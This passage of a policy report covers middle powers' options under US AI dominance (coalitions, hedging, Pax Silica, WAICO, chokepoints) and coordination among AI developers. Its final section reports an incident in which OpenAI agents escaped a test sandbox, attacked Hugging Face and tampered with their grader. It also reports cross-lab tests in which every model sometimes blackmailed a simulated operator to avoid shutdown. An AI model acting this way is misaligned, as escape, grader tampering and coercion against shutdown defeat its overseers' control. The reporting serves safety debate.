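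Data is probably the smallest problem, because most of what developers use is already public. The main expense is paying experts to write and correct examples, and members could split that cost. Governments also hold health, legal and industrial records that private companies can't easily get, though privacy law limits how far a joint project could use them.

### Time

Leicht estimates that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would get scarcer, American developers would pull further ahead and Washington would become more alert to the threat. He fears that by the time ministers agreed to spend $500 billion, they would need $600 billion and have to negotiate again.

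The EU's planned data centres illustrate how slowly governments move. More than a year passed between the Commission's plan and its tender. Leicht gives 18 to 24 months as a realistic time to build a large data centre. Even if the Commission chose the winners by the end of 2026, most sites would therefore open in the second half of 2028, when Blackwell chips would be several years old.

### Staying a few months behind

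A cheaper option is *fast following*, which means aiming for a model some months behind the best. Leicht describes two ways to do this. A coalition could do all its own research at a slower pace, but this would cost nearly as much as matching the frontier and produce models that few people would choose. Or it could copy the leader by studying its published work and distilling its models, which is much cheaper but works only while the leader's models are available to study.

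Leicht also doubts that Washington would tolerate a follower that gave away an open model four months after each American release. Dangerous capabilities would reach criminals and hostile states on a fixed schedule, and American companies would have only four months to sell each new model before a free one competed with it. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested presenting the plan to the Americans as a way to keep the best open model from being Chinese, but Leicht thought they would worry more about the competition. A coalition could avoid part of this problem by not releasing its model openly.

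Abecassis and colleagues add that following gets more expensive, because the follower needs new subsidies every year to keep up with a leader whose advantage reinforces itself.

These objections are strong if the coalition follows the leader in order to compete, but weaker if it does so as insurance. In June 2026, a government with its own model four months behind Fable 5 would have lost some capability but kept most of its services running. Even a mediocre model would also give the coalition a better fallback in negotiations. In the bargaining example from alliance theory, a better fallback was enough to make a deal with the leader possible. Leicht had himself recommended, in *Import Imperatives*, combining domestic models below the frontier with imports of the best ones.

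### Betting on a different method

A coalition could also try to get ahead by using approaches the leaders aren't using. Juijn and colleagues argued in 2024 that Europe could not beat American companies by copying their method, because the companies had more compute and years of unpublished know-how. They proposed three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as combining neural networks with formal logic, building systems with mathematically proven limits, and studying the internal workings of models closely enough to steer them.

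Trying several programmes raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 5% chance of a breakthrough and the chances are independent, three programmes have a 14% chance of at least one, and ten have a 40% chance. But if ten programmes share 400,000 chips equally, each gets 40,000. Juijn and colleagues still want a very large cluster, because they expect any successful approach to need a lot of compute eventually.

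If a coalition discovers a better method and publishes it, as research laboratories normally do, American companies could apply it on far more chips. The coalition would have paid for a public good and gained little advantage. Keeping the method secret would help for a while, but employees change jobs and spies could steal it. If the discovery makes AI safer, the coalition would welcome its spread to the leading companies. Seeking better methods therefore suits a project whose main aim is trustworthy AI better than one meant to make its members independent.

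Leicht rejects betting on a different method, arguing that only one method has ever produced a frontier model and that a coalition with a single chance should copy it exactly. The strongest evidence against this view is DeepSeek, which got close to the frontier in early 2025 with less money. But it did so mainly by using the standard method more efficiently, and American companies could copy its improvements.

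### What exists so far

Europe has started on a much smaller version. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC JU (2026) opened a competition for a European model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The aim was to outperform the best systems in the world, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). On 19 June, a week after the American cut-off, the Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). gram.pl's *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (2026) names the German research organisation Fraunhofer as its partner. EUROPA will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it would show "that we can match the best"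 (Pala, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, 2026).

EUROPA's prize is unlikely to provide enough compute to build a frontier model. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports that EUROPA gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, as does Granted AI's grant listing. The EuroHPC machines counted in 2024 and Jupiter together have about 56,000 chips, so 2.5% is about 1,400. If those were all H100s running at 40% of their top speed for a year, they could do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Juijn and colleagues give 10²⁵ as the scale of GPT-4, released in March 2023. EuroHPC has been adding machines, and developers now get more out of each calculation, so EUROPA should end up with a better model than GPT-4, but it would need far more compute to match the best models of 2026.

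Mistral appears to have at least as much compute as this award provides, contrary to AI Central's claim that no private European company does. AI Central's own article reports that Mistral has 13,800 Nvidia chips in a new data centre near Paris. EuroHPC would need more than half a million chips for the award's 2.5% share to match that number.

EUROPA avoids one common mistake of joint European projects, because the Commission gave the whole prize to one group instead of dividing it among the member states. But this leaves Europe without a second team if that group fails.

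Public laboratories in a single country have already trained a usable model from scratch. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the national supercomputing centre, released Apertus and its training data in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion word fragments, which works out at about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Apertus was never meant to compete with frontier models.

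Private firms are combining too. AI Central reports that Cohere, Canada's main developer, bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026. The purchase put two middle-power developers under one management without a treaty, but it also put Germany's best-known AI company under foreign ownership. The same could happen to the national partners in a joint company.

### How Washington could break up the coalition

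A coalition that raised the money would still have to withstand American opposition, which Leicht expects to take two forms. The United States could withhold chips and coding agents, or it could retaliate on unrelated matters with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or less help for Ukraine. He knows of no AI policy that would protect members against the second form. Their vulnerability to it depends on how much they need the United States in general.

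Washington could also make side deals with individual members. Suppose a member thinks the project has a 30% chance of success, values success at 100, and must pay 10 as its share of the cost. Staying is worth 30 minus 10, or 20. If the United States offers it benefits worth 25 to leave, perhaps in the form of data centres and an exemption from export controls, it gains 5 by accepting. It will leave unless it would lose more than 5 in other ways by doing so.

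Leicht's remedy is to make every member pay at the start, with no refunds. In the example, the member has then spent the 10 whether it stays or leaves, so staying is worth the full 30 and an offer of 25 is no longer enough to draw it away. This is the third of the five conditions from alliance theory, that contributions should be hard to withdraw. Britain's exit from the ELDO rocket programme shows what can happen without it.

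Paying in advance helps less if other things go wrong. The table shows the value of staying in the coalition in each case, which a side deal must exceed to draw a member away.

| | Share not yet paid | Share already paid |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a 30% chance of success | 20 | 30 |
| A partner leaves, and the chance falls to 20% | 10 | 20 |
| The United States also threatens those who stay with losses of 15 | −5 | 5 |

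In the last row, a member that hasn't paid will leave even without an offer, and one that has paid will leave for almost any reasonable offer. The first departure matters most because it lets Washington secure each later one with a smaller offer.

Money that members can't recover also keeps a failing project going. Tan and colleagues instead recommend clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company misses them. A coalition could combine the two approaches by locking in members' money but releasing it to the company in stages. A member that left would lose its share, but the members could still vote together to stop the project.

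### Who would refuse to join?

Leicht thinks it unlikely that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. All three depend on the United States for security and still believe they can get good terms from it on their own. He would let them join later, but on less favorable terms, and he expects more interest if the United States cuts off access to its models again. He points to Canada, whose relations with Washington worsened faster than anyone expected.

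Paying in advance holds a coalition together once it exists, but it doesn't solve this problem. Britain has paid nothing yet, so it compares the original 20 with an American offer of 25 and stays out. Irrevocable payment may even make the coalition harder to form, because by joining, Britain would give up the chance to accept a better offer later.

The coalition needs those three countries for leverage as well as money. Leicht's plan for getting chips relies on the coalition's control of things that Nvidia and the United States need, and two of the most important are South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment. Without those countries, the coalition's main asset is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. A commentator writing as guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no influence in past talks on export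 controls. If anything, it attracted more American pressure, because the United States could threaten Europe in so many other areas.

Leicht also hopes that Washington won't take the project seriously until its chips are running. American officials might well ignore it after so many failed European attempts to catch up. But it is hard to see how several parliaments could approve $500 billion quietly, or how ministers could convince voters that the project will match American AI without also convincing Washington. The chips would also need replacing within a few years, which would give the United States a second chance to refuse to supply them.

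Guywj proposes that middle powers bargain for access to American models before building their own. They would form a coalition and use its combined control over lithography machines, memory, energy and industrial data as leverage. This would save them $500 billion if it worked. If the coalition collapsed, they would have learned at little expense that a larger project would have failed too, since both depend on the same governments resisting the same side deals.

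This order is sensible, but if the bargain failed, the coalition would need the same machines and memory to get chips for its own project. By then the United States would have had a warning and some time to find other suppliers.

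## What do states gain and lose by aligning with the leader or hedging?

Most governments buy American AI services, use free Chinese models for some purposes, and decide which international groups to join. They are not building a frontier model or organising a coalition to bargain for one. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four options for them: specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other states, or hedging by using several suppliers. Four months after the paper came out, the United States withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which weakened the case for aligning.

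### Four options

A state that specialises tries to make something that AI developers need and can't get elsewhere, as the Netherlands does with ASML's lithography machines and Taiwan does with TSMC's chips. Chatham House recommends choosing one or two such areas and trading the product for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. The hard part is guessing what developers will need in ten years, and then keeping the company that makes it. Google bought the British developer DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now counts this as a major strategic loss for Britain. (DeepMind might never have reached the frontier without Google's money and chips, so it is hard to say how much Britain lost.)

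A state that aligns gets the best technology quickly and leaves the cost of developing it to others. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. The Emirates used their money, energy and location to negotiate access to advanced models and a large site in Abu Dhabi. Chatham House admits that aligning is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able to provide access". In June 2026 that bet failed for eighteen days, because the order against Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, including those whose governments had negotiated access.

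The best argument for sharing sovereignty is that the leader finds it harder to isolate one member of a bloc. States can share sovereignty by buying computing jointly, adopting the same procurement standards and bargaining with developers as a single customer, without training a frontier model together. Chatham House suggests that small groups may do this more easily than the European Union, whose members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. The Gulf states, for example, could form a group based on cheap energy, and the Nordic countries could form one based on a climate that keeps data centres cool.

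Hedging suits states that have good engineers and face no urgent military threat. Japan rents American cloud services and uses Nvidia chips, but also invests in Japanese-language models for government work. Open-weight models make hedging cheaper, because a government can adapt several and drop any that perform poorly. But a hedging state must pay to make different systems work together, and all its suppliers may come to distrust it for also buying from their rivals.

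The options overlap. The Netherlands has a chokepoint, belongs to the EU and joined an American-led group in June.

### What the United States offers

That group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is about a page long. Members say they will work together on everything from minerals to frontier models, and will build only networks and data centres that "countries or entities of concern" do not control. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners, a term the declaration does not define. It also contains no budget, voting rules, penalties or procedure for removing a member.

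Pax Silica had 24 members by August 2026, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. Most bring something the United States wants. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* lists Japanese and South Korean chipmaking, Australian minerals, Indian engineers and money from at least three members' sovereign wealth funds. The EU signed on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, though refusing would probably not have brought the model back any sooner. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives safer supply chains and new business opportunities as the reasons for signing.

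At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It commits them to prefer pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. This may become a drawback of aligning for some governments if Washington later cites the statement against their safety rules.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is more commercial. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the US government selects some and supports them with loans, insurance and diplomacy. A buyer gets a working system from one group of suppliers, often on better terms than it could arrange alone. But the order requires every package to comply with American export controls, so another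 letter from the commerce secretary could interrupt a package that the Commerce Department had promoted.

### What China offers

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Viet Nam, Iran, Brunei, Sudan and Togo signed two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and by November the agreement had 38 signatories. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and Russia accepted it later that month.

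China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It plans to help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, start joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). It could do all of this without giving members orders or inspecting developers. A small member's influence will depend on the organisation's voting rules and on who funds it, and China is already its founder and host.

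The benefits so far are modest. China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Even if only the 37 signatories other than China used them, each would get an average of about 27 places a year.

China's more valuable offer is its open-weight models, which a country can download without joining anything. According to AI Central, they cost 60–90% less than the top American models for the same amount of text. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the Chinese share of use by American firms rose from about 11% before February to over 30% in the summer. AI Central links the rise to the June cut-off, but the comparison starts four months before that, so price must explain some of the rise. OpenRouter's customers also already like to switch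 between models.

In alliance theory's terms, the United States is offering a club good, because it can refuse a country its best models and chips. China's offer is closer to a public good, since once Beijing has released a model, it would find it hard to stop a country from using it. Washington therefore has a stronger threat, which it began to use within weeks of the Shanghai ceremony.

### The warning, and four responses

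In August the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement against joining "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, which relays a Reuters report. IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* noted that officials might still change the wording.

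In October the department said on the record that no country would count as a trusted member of Pax Silica if it was also "substantively engaging" in rival AI projects, Business Standard reported. Given the word "substantively", a country that signs the Chinese agreement and then does very little might still qualify.

Kazakhstan is the hardest case because it belongs to both groups. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. It has a deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia for a "data centre valley", and its officials report a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. In July President Tokayev praised China's leadership in creating WAICO, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In October Kazakhstan was still a member of both. If the United States expelled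 it, it would lose a partner with large mineral reserves, but if it let Kazakhstan stay, other states would learn that the warning would not be enforced.

Indonesia, which has nickel and copper to bargain with, joined WAICO but is not in Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government, told reporters that the country should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system".

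Singapore is aligned with the United States but says it is also considering WAICO. Anthropic is opening an office in Singapore, so the country has more American business to lose than Indonesia does.

Saudi Arabia has joined neither group and hedges through companies. Its AI company Humain launched a platform in September that runs on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom is expanding its computing capacity with Nvidia chips. This may be the most practical kind of hedging, because it combines the best available chips with a model that nobody can take back, and it requires no formal agreement to which Washington could object.

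Even close allies hedge to some extent. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Business Standard that Japan would still use cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk work.

### When is a backup worth paying for?

A state can use a simple calculation to decide which services to hedge. Suppose the best American model is worth 10 a year to a state and an open-weight alternative is worth 7. Keeping the alternative ready costs 1 a year. A state that hedges therefore gets 9 in normal times and 6 during a cut-off, while a state that relies only on the American model gets 10 in normal times.

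The value a state gets during a cut-off depends on the service. An office that drafts letters can go back to older tools, which provide value at a rate of perhaps 2 a year. A power grid that relies on the model to find attackers might suffer losses at a rate of 30 a year. The table shows the average yearly value for different amounts of time without access.

| Share of the year cut off | Office work, no backup | Power grid, no backup | Either one, with backup |
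|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5% (about eighteen days) | 9.6 | 8 | 8.85 |
| 20% (about ten weeks) | 8.4 | 2 | 8.4 |

With these invented numbers, a backup for office work is worth having only if cut-offs last more than ten weeks a year, while ten days a year is enough to justify one for the power grid. This supports Chatham House's advice to build real independence in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and to accept dependence elsewhere.

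On the same numbers, the State Department's warning may not persuade everyone. If aligned states lose access for 5% of the year, a hedging state with a vulnerable grid would have to lose it for more than a third of the year before aligning became the better choice. If aligned states never lost access, nobody would pay for a backup. The most effective way for Washington to discourage hedging may be to stop cutting off aligned states' access.

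The calculation leaves out the chips needed to run a backup model, which are usually American. If leaving Pax Silica meant losing Nvidia's next generation of chips as well as the best models, the backup would be worth less each year and the warning would be more persuasive.

### Contracts, data centres and mutual dependence

A state that chooses to depend on the leader can still try to make a cut-off less likely or less damaging. A contract with an American developer binds only the developer, and the US government can override it. Chatham House therefore recommends intergovernmental agreements that guarantee access and set out when either side may suspend it.

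The most useful clause might be a notice period. The June order ended after eighteen days, so if Washington had been required to give its allies thirty days' notice, the dispute could have been over before anyone lost access to the model. But Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it treated the situation in June as an emergency.

Data centres on a country's own territory keep data under local law and guarantee some computing power, but an American company that runs its model there can still withhold updates or the keys that unlock the model. A local data centre protects a country best when the centre can also run an open-weight model.

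States can create mutual dependence, so that cutting them off also hurts the leader. Emirati investment in American data centres does this to some extent. In June, foreigners' main protection was accidental, because American customers also lost the models and had the same reason to complain. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and Washington would face much less pressure to lift it.

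### Could allies withhold what the leader needs?

A country that controls a chokepoint could go further and threaten to stop supplying the leader. The strength of that threat depends on how much damage a cutoff would do, which differs a lot between products. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What allies withhold | When the US would feel it | Who else gets hurt | Could the US replace it? |
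|---|---|---|---|
| New Dutch lithography machines | After a year or more | ASML, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea | Not for many years |
| Dutch spare parts and repairs | Within weeks or months | Every buyer of advanced chips | Partly, by stripping other machines |
| South Korean memory | Within months | SK Hynix and Samsung | Partly, from the American firm Micron |
| Japanese chipmaking chemicals | When stocks run out, probably within months | Japanese suppliers and Asian chipmakers | Probably within a few years |

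A ban on new Dutch machines would take the longest to work, although it sounds the most impressive. ASML sells to chipmakers, so the ban would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, none of which had any part in the American decision. Their existing machines would keep running, so American AI developers would notice only when the chipmakers failed to expand on schedule, long after an eighteen-day cut-off had ended.

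Withholding repairs would hurt sooner, because lithography machines need constant maintenance. It would also reduce the supply of advanced chips for phones, cars and Europe's own data centres. The United States could retaliate directly, since ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. Without them, ASML could not finish those machines for any customer. Each side could stop production, and the Netherlands would be risking one of its most valuable companies for access to a chatbot or a cyber-defence tool.

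South Korean memory is probably the stronger source of leverage. The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 80% every six months. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped deliveries for six months while Micron kept supplying its roughly one-fifth share of the memory for AI chips, total compute at the end would be about 64% of what the industry had planned. But the two companies would lose some of their most profitable sales, and South Korea would antagonize the United States, whose troops it relies on for protection. The shortage would also help China catch up.

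The closest precedent suggests that the target of such a restriction adapts. In July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running by using stockpiles and new suppliers, and the government funded domestic production. Some Japanese firms lost business, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Japan had kept granting some licences, so a complete ban might have hurt more. China has also used its hold on critical minerals in disputes with the United States, as IBTimes UK notes, but it doesn't rely on the United States for defence.

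Chokepoints are therefore poor tools for demanding access that a state has never had. They may work better for deterring the leader from cutting off access the state already has, if the response is fast, limited and written down in advance. For instance, the Netherlands could agree to give American chip factories priority for repairs as long as Dutch users keep access to American models. Washington would know that a cut-off would end that priority, and neither side would have to threaten to shut down the whole industry.

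The leverage may also shrink. The governments that met to launch Pax Silica discussed how to remove "single points of failure" from the supply chain, and ASML is one such point. By helping to make the chain more secure, members that control chokepoints could help the United States find substitutes for what they sell.

### Alliances that the leader would run

Some proposals would turn this kind of dependence into a coalition under American leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described one in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente", democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for support. Eventually even the adversaries would do better to accept the same offer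 than to compete. Amodei has a stake in this proposal because his company would be one of the coalition's main suppliers.

The physicist Max Tegmark answered in "The Hopium Wars" (2024) that nobody knows how to control the AI that such a coalition would be racing to build, so a democratic victory could end as badly as any other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety is the lead divided by the rival's enmity, so a larger lead adds no safety if enmity grows in proportion. If an entente doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but fear of it also doubled China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. The offer to share the benefits is meant to prevent that rise in enmity, but it can work only if China believes it.

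Amodei says little about how members would share control. Belfield's July 2025 plan for a US-led public-private partnership gives allies a more definite role. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in one very large project. Separately, an international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a single company or state.

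The members' engineers would also learn how to build the system, but the chip rule would make it harder for any member to leave and start again alone. The United States would have to share its most decisive technology while it still led, which it has almost never done.

### What would stop the leader from changing the terms?

The United States has repeatedly changed its terms for foreign access to AI chips and models since the start of 2025. That January, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different rights to buy chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. Pax Silica then promised trusted partners access to everything, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that this promise came with no licensing requirements "yet". In June, Washington cut off all foreigners' access to two models. In October, it added a condition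 about membership of other groups that is not in the declaration its partners had signed.

In the successful precedent, Intelsat, an act of Congress and the value of a shared network helped hold the United States to its promise. Neither protection exists for AI yet. Congress could require the government to consult an ally before cutting it off. A later Congress could repeal that law, but repealing it would take longer than cutting off an ally by letter.

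One weakness of an entente is that the leader needs its allies most while it is still competing with China. If the strategy works and China accepts the offer, the allies' support matters much less to the leader, which then has much less reason to keep rewarding them. Britain was an ally in this position in 1945.

Allies can reduce the risk by securing benefits early, in forms the leader can't easily take back, such as trained engineers and chips on their own soil. The United States could also give them working copies of its older models to run on those chips. A cut-off would then set an ally back by perhaps six months instead of leaving it with nothing. American officials would object that each additional copy increases the risk of theft, and after the theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco, the allies would need to show they could guard the models.

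## How far can rival AI developers coordinate?

An ally that secures good terms from Washington still depends on how a few companies build their models, and how fast. These companies compete for customers, staff and chips, but they also cooperate. Their cooperation ranges from warning each other about new jailbreaks to one company's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. Most of what they have done has required them to give up little.

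### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The second is threats, such as who is attacking and by what route. The third is signs of "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to operate without human control.

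Members have good reason to take part because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But a company that reports a weakness in its own model also reveals it to competitors. The agreement is voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says, so members decide what to share. The channel is private, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning has ever delayed a release. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still asking for clearer legal protection for companies that share.

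### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual outside safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their findings that August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

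Anthropic put OpenAI's models and its own into invented situations that gave them a chance to misbehave. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. Every model tested sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

A company has little reason to praise a rival's model, so Anthropic's favorable verdict on o3 is more believable than the same verdict from OpenAI would be. The rankings are less reliable, because each company designed its tests while working on its own models. Both companies tested only models that were already on sale, so neither could have stopped the release of a dangerous one.

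According to TechCrunch, Anthropic soon afterwards cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Testing a model's safety and copying the model both require asking it many questions, so it is hard to allow one and block the other.

### Sharing access and compute

Project Glasswing, the defensive programme that Anthropic launched in April 2026, gave partners including its competitors Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. They could use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. OpenAI was not among the launch partners. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits, but companies outside the programme had to defend themselves without the model. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an analysis in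 ProMarket arguing that this exclusive access could break competition law.

Rivals also rent compute to each other. Elon Musk's xAI, which sells a competing model, has rented capacity to Anthropic, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. In these ordinary business deals, the owner earns money from its chips and the tenant gets compute without waiting to build a data centre. The deals make the tenant more capable but don't by themselves make anyone safer.

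A company that rents compute to an AI developer could help with safety arrangements. It knows roughly how much compute the developer is using, which is useful for checking whether the developer has slowed down. It could also threaten not to renew the lease.

Some of these companies also own stakes in each other. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A company loses less when a rival it partly owns wins. In the race models, this would count as lower enmity, which usually reduces the danger. Competition authorities tend to think the same shareholdings give companies a reason to compete less hard.

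### Slowing down together

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused some of its training.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their signatures did not commit their employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum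 grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Amodei (2026) published the most detailed proposal from a developer, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

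His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step could use checkpoints, as Holland & Knight explain. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer trained it further. Companies could also limit the compute in a training run or the use of AI to improve AI.

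Critics questioned the urgency. Amodei feared that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accepts that the July attack happened but objects that he never explains how it led him to this forecast.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk expected that research would not slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to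 build the next one.

Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November. In a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes, Amodei also announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he had said would help. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival that continued at full speed would increase that length by about 27% in six weeks.

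### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

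President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each can pick its own. They agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but not to slow down. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

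The accord may have more effect than its wording suggests. A board committee that receives an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim later, especially in court, that it wasn't warned. But this depends on the company choosing an auditor willing to write the warning.

### A promise that depended on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic made a unilateral promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures were not ready for them, regardless of what anyone else did. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

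The new condition closely resembles how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Under this condition, the promise lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If both companies follow these policies, one careless competitor could lead both to lower their standards.

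In June 2026 Anthropic made a different conditional promise. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This could bring rivals together, because each would know that its own restraint would lead others to show restraint. It requires a way to check that developers have slowed down or paused, which is the main purpose of the embedded evaluators.

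Anthropic's position is still not entirely settled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Slowing down differs from pausing, but a rival has reason to be unsure what Anthropic would do in an emergency.

### Stepping aside for a rival

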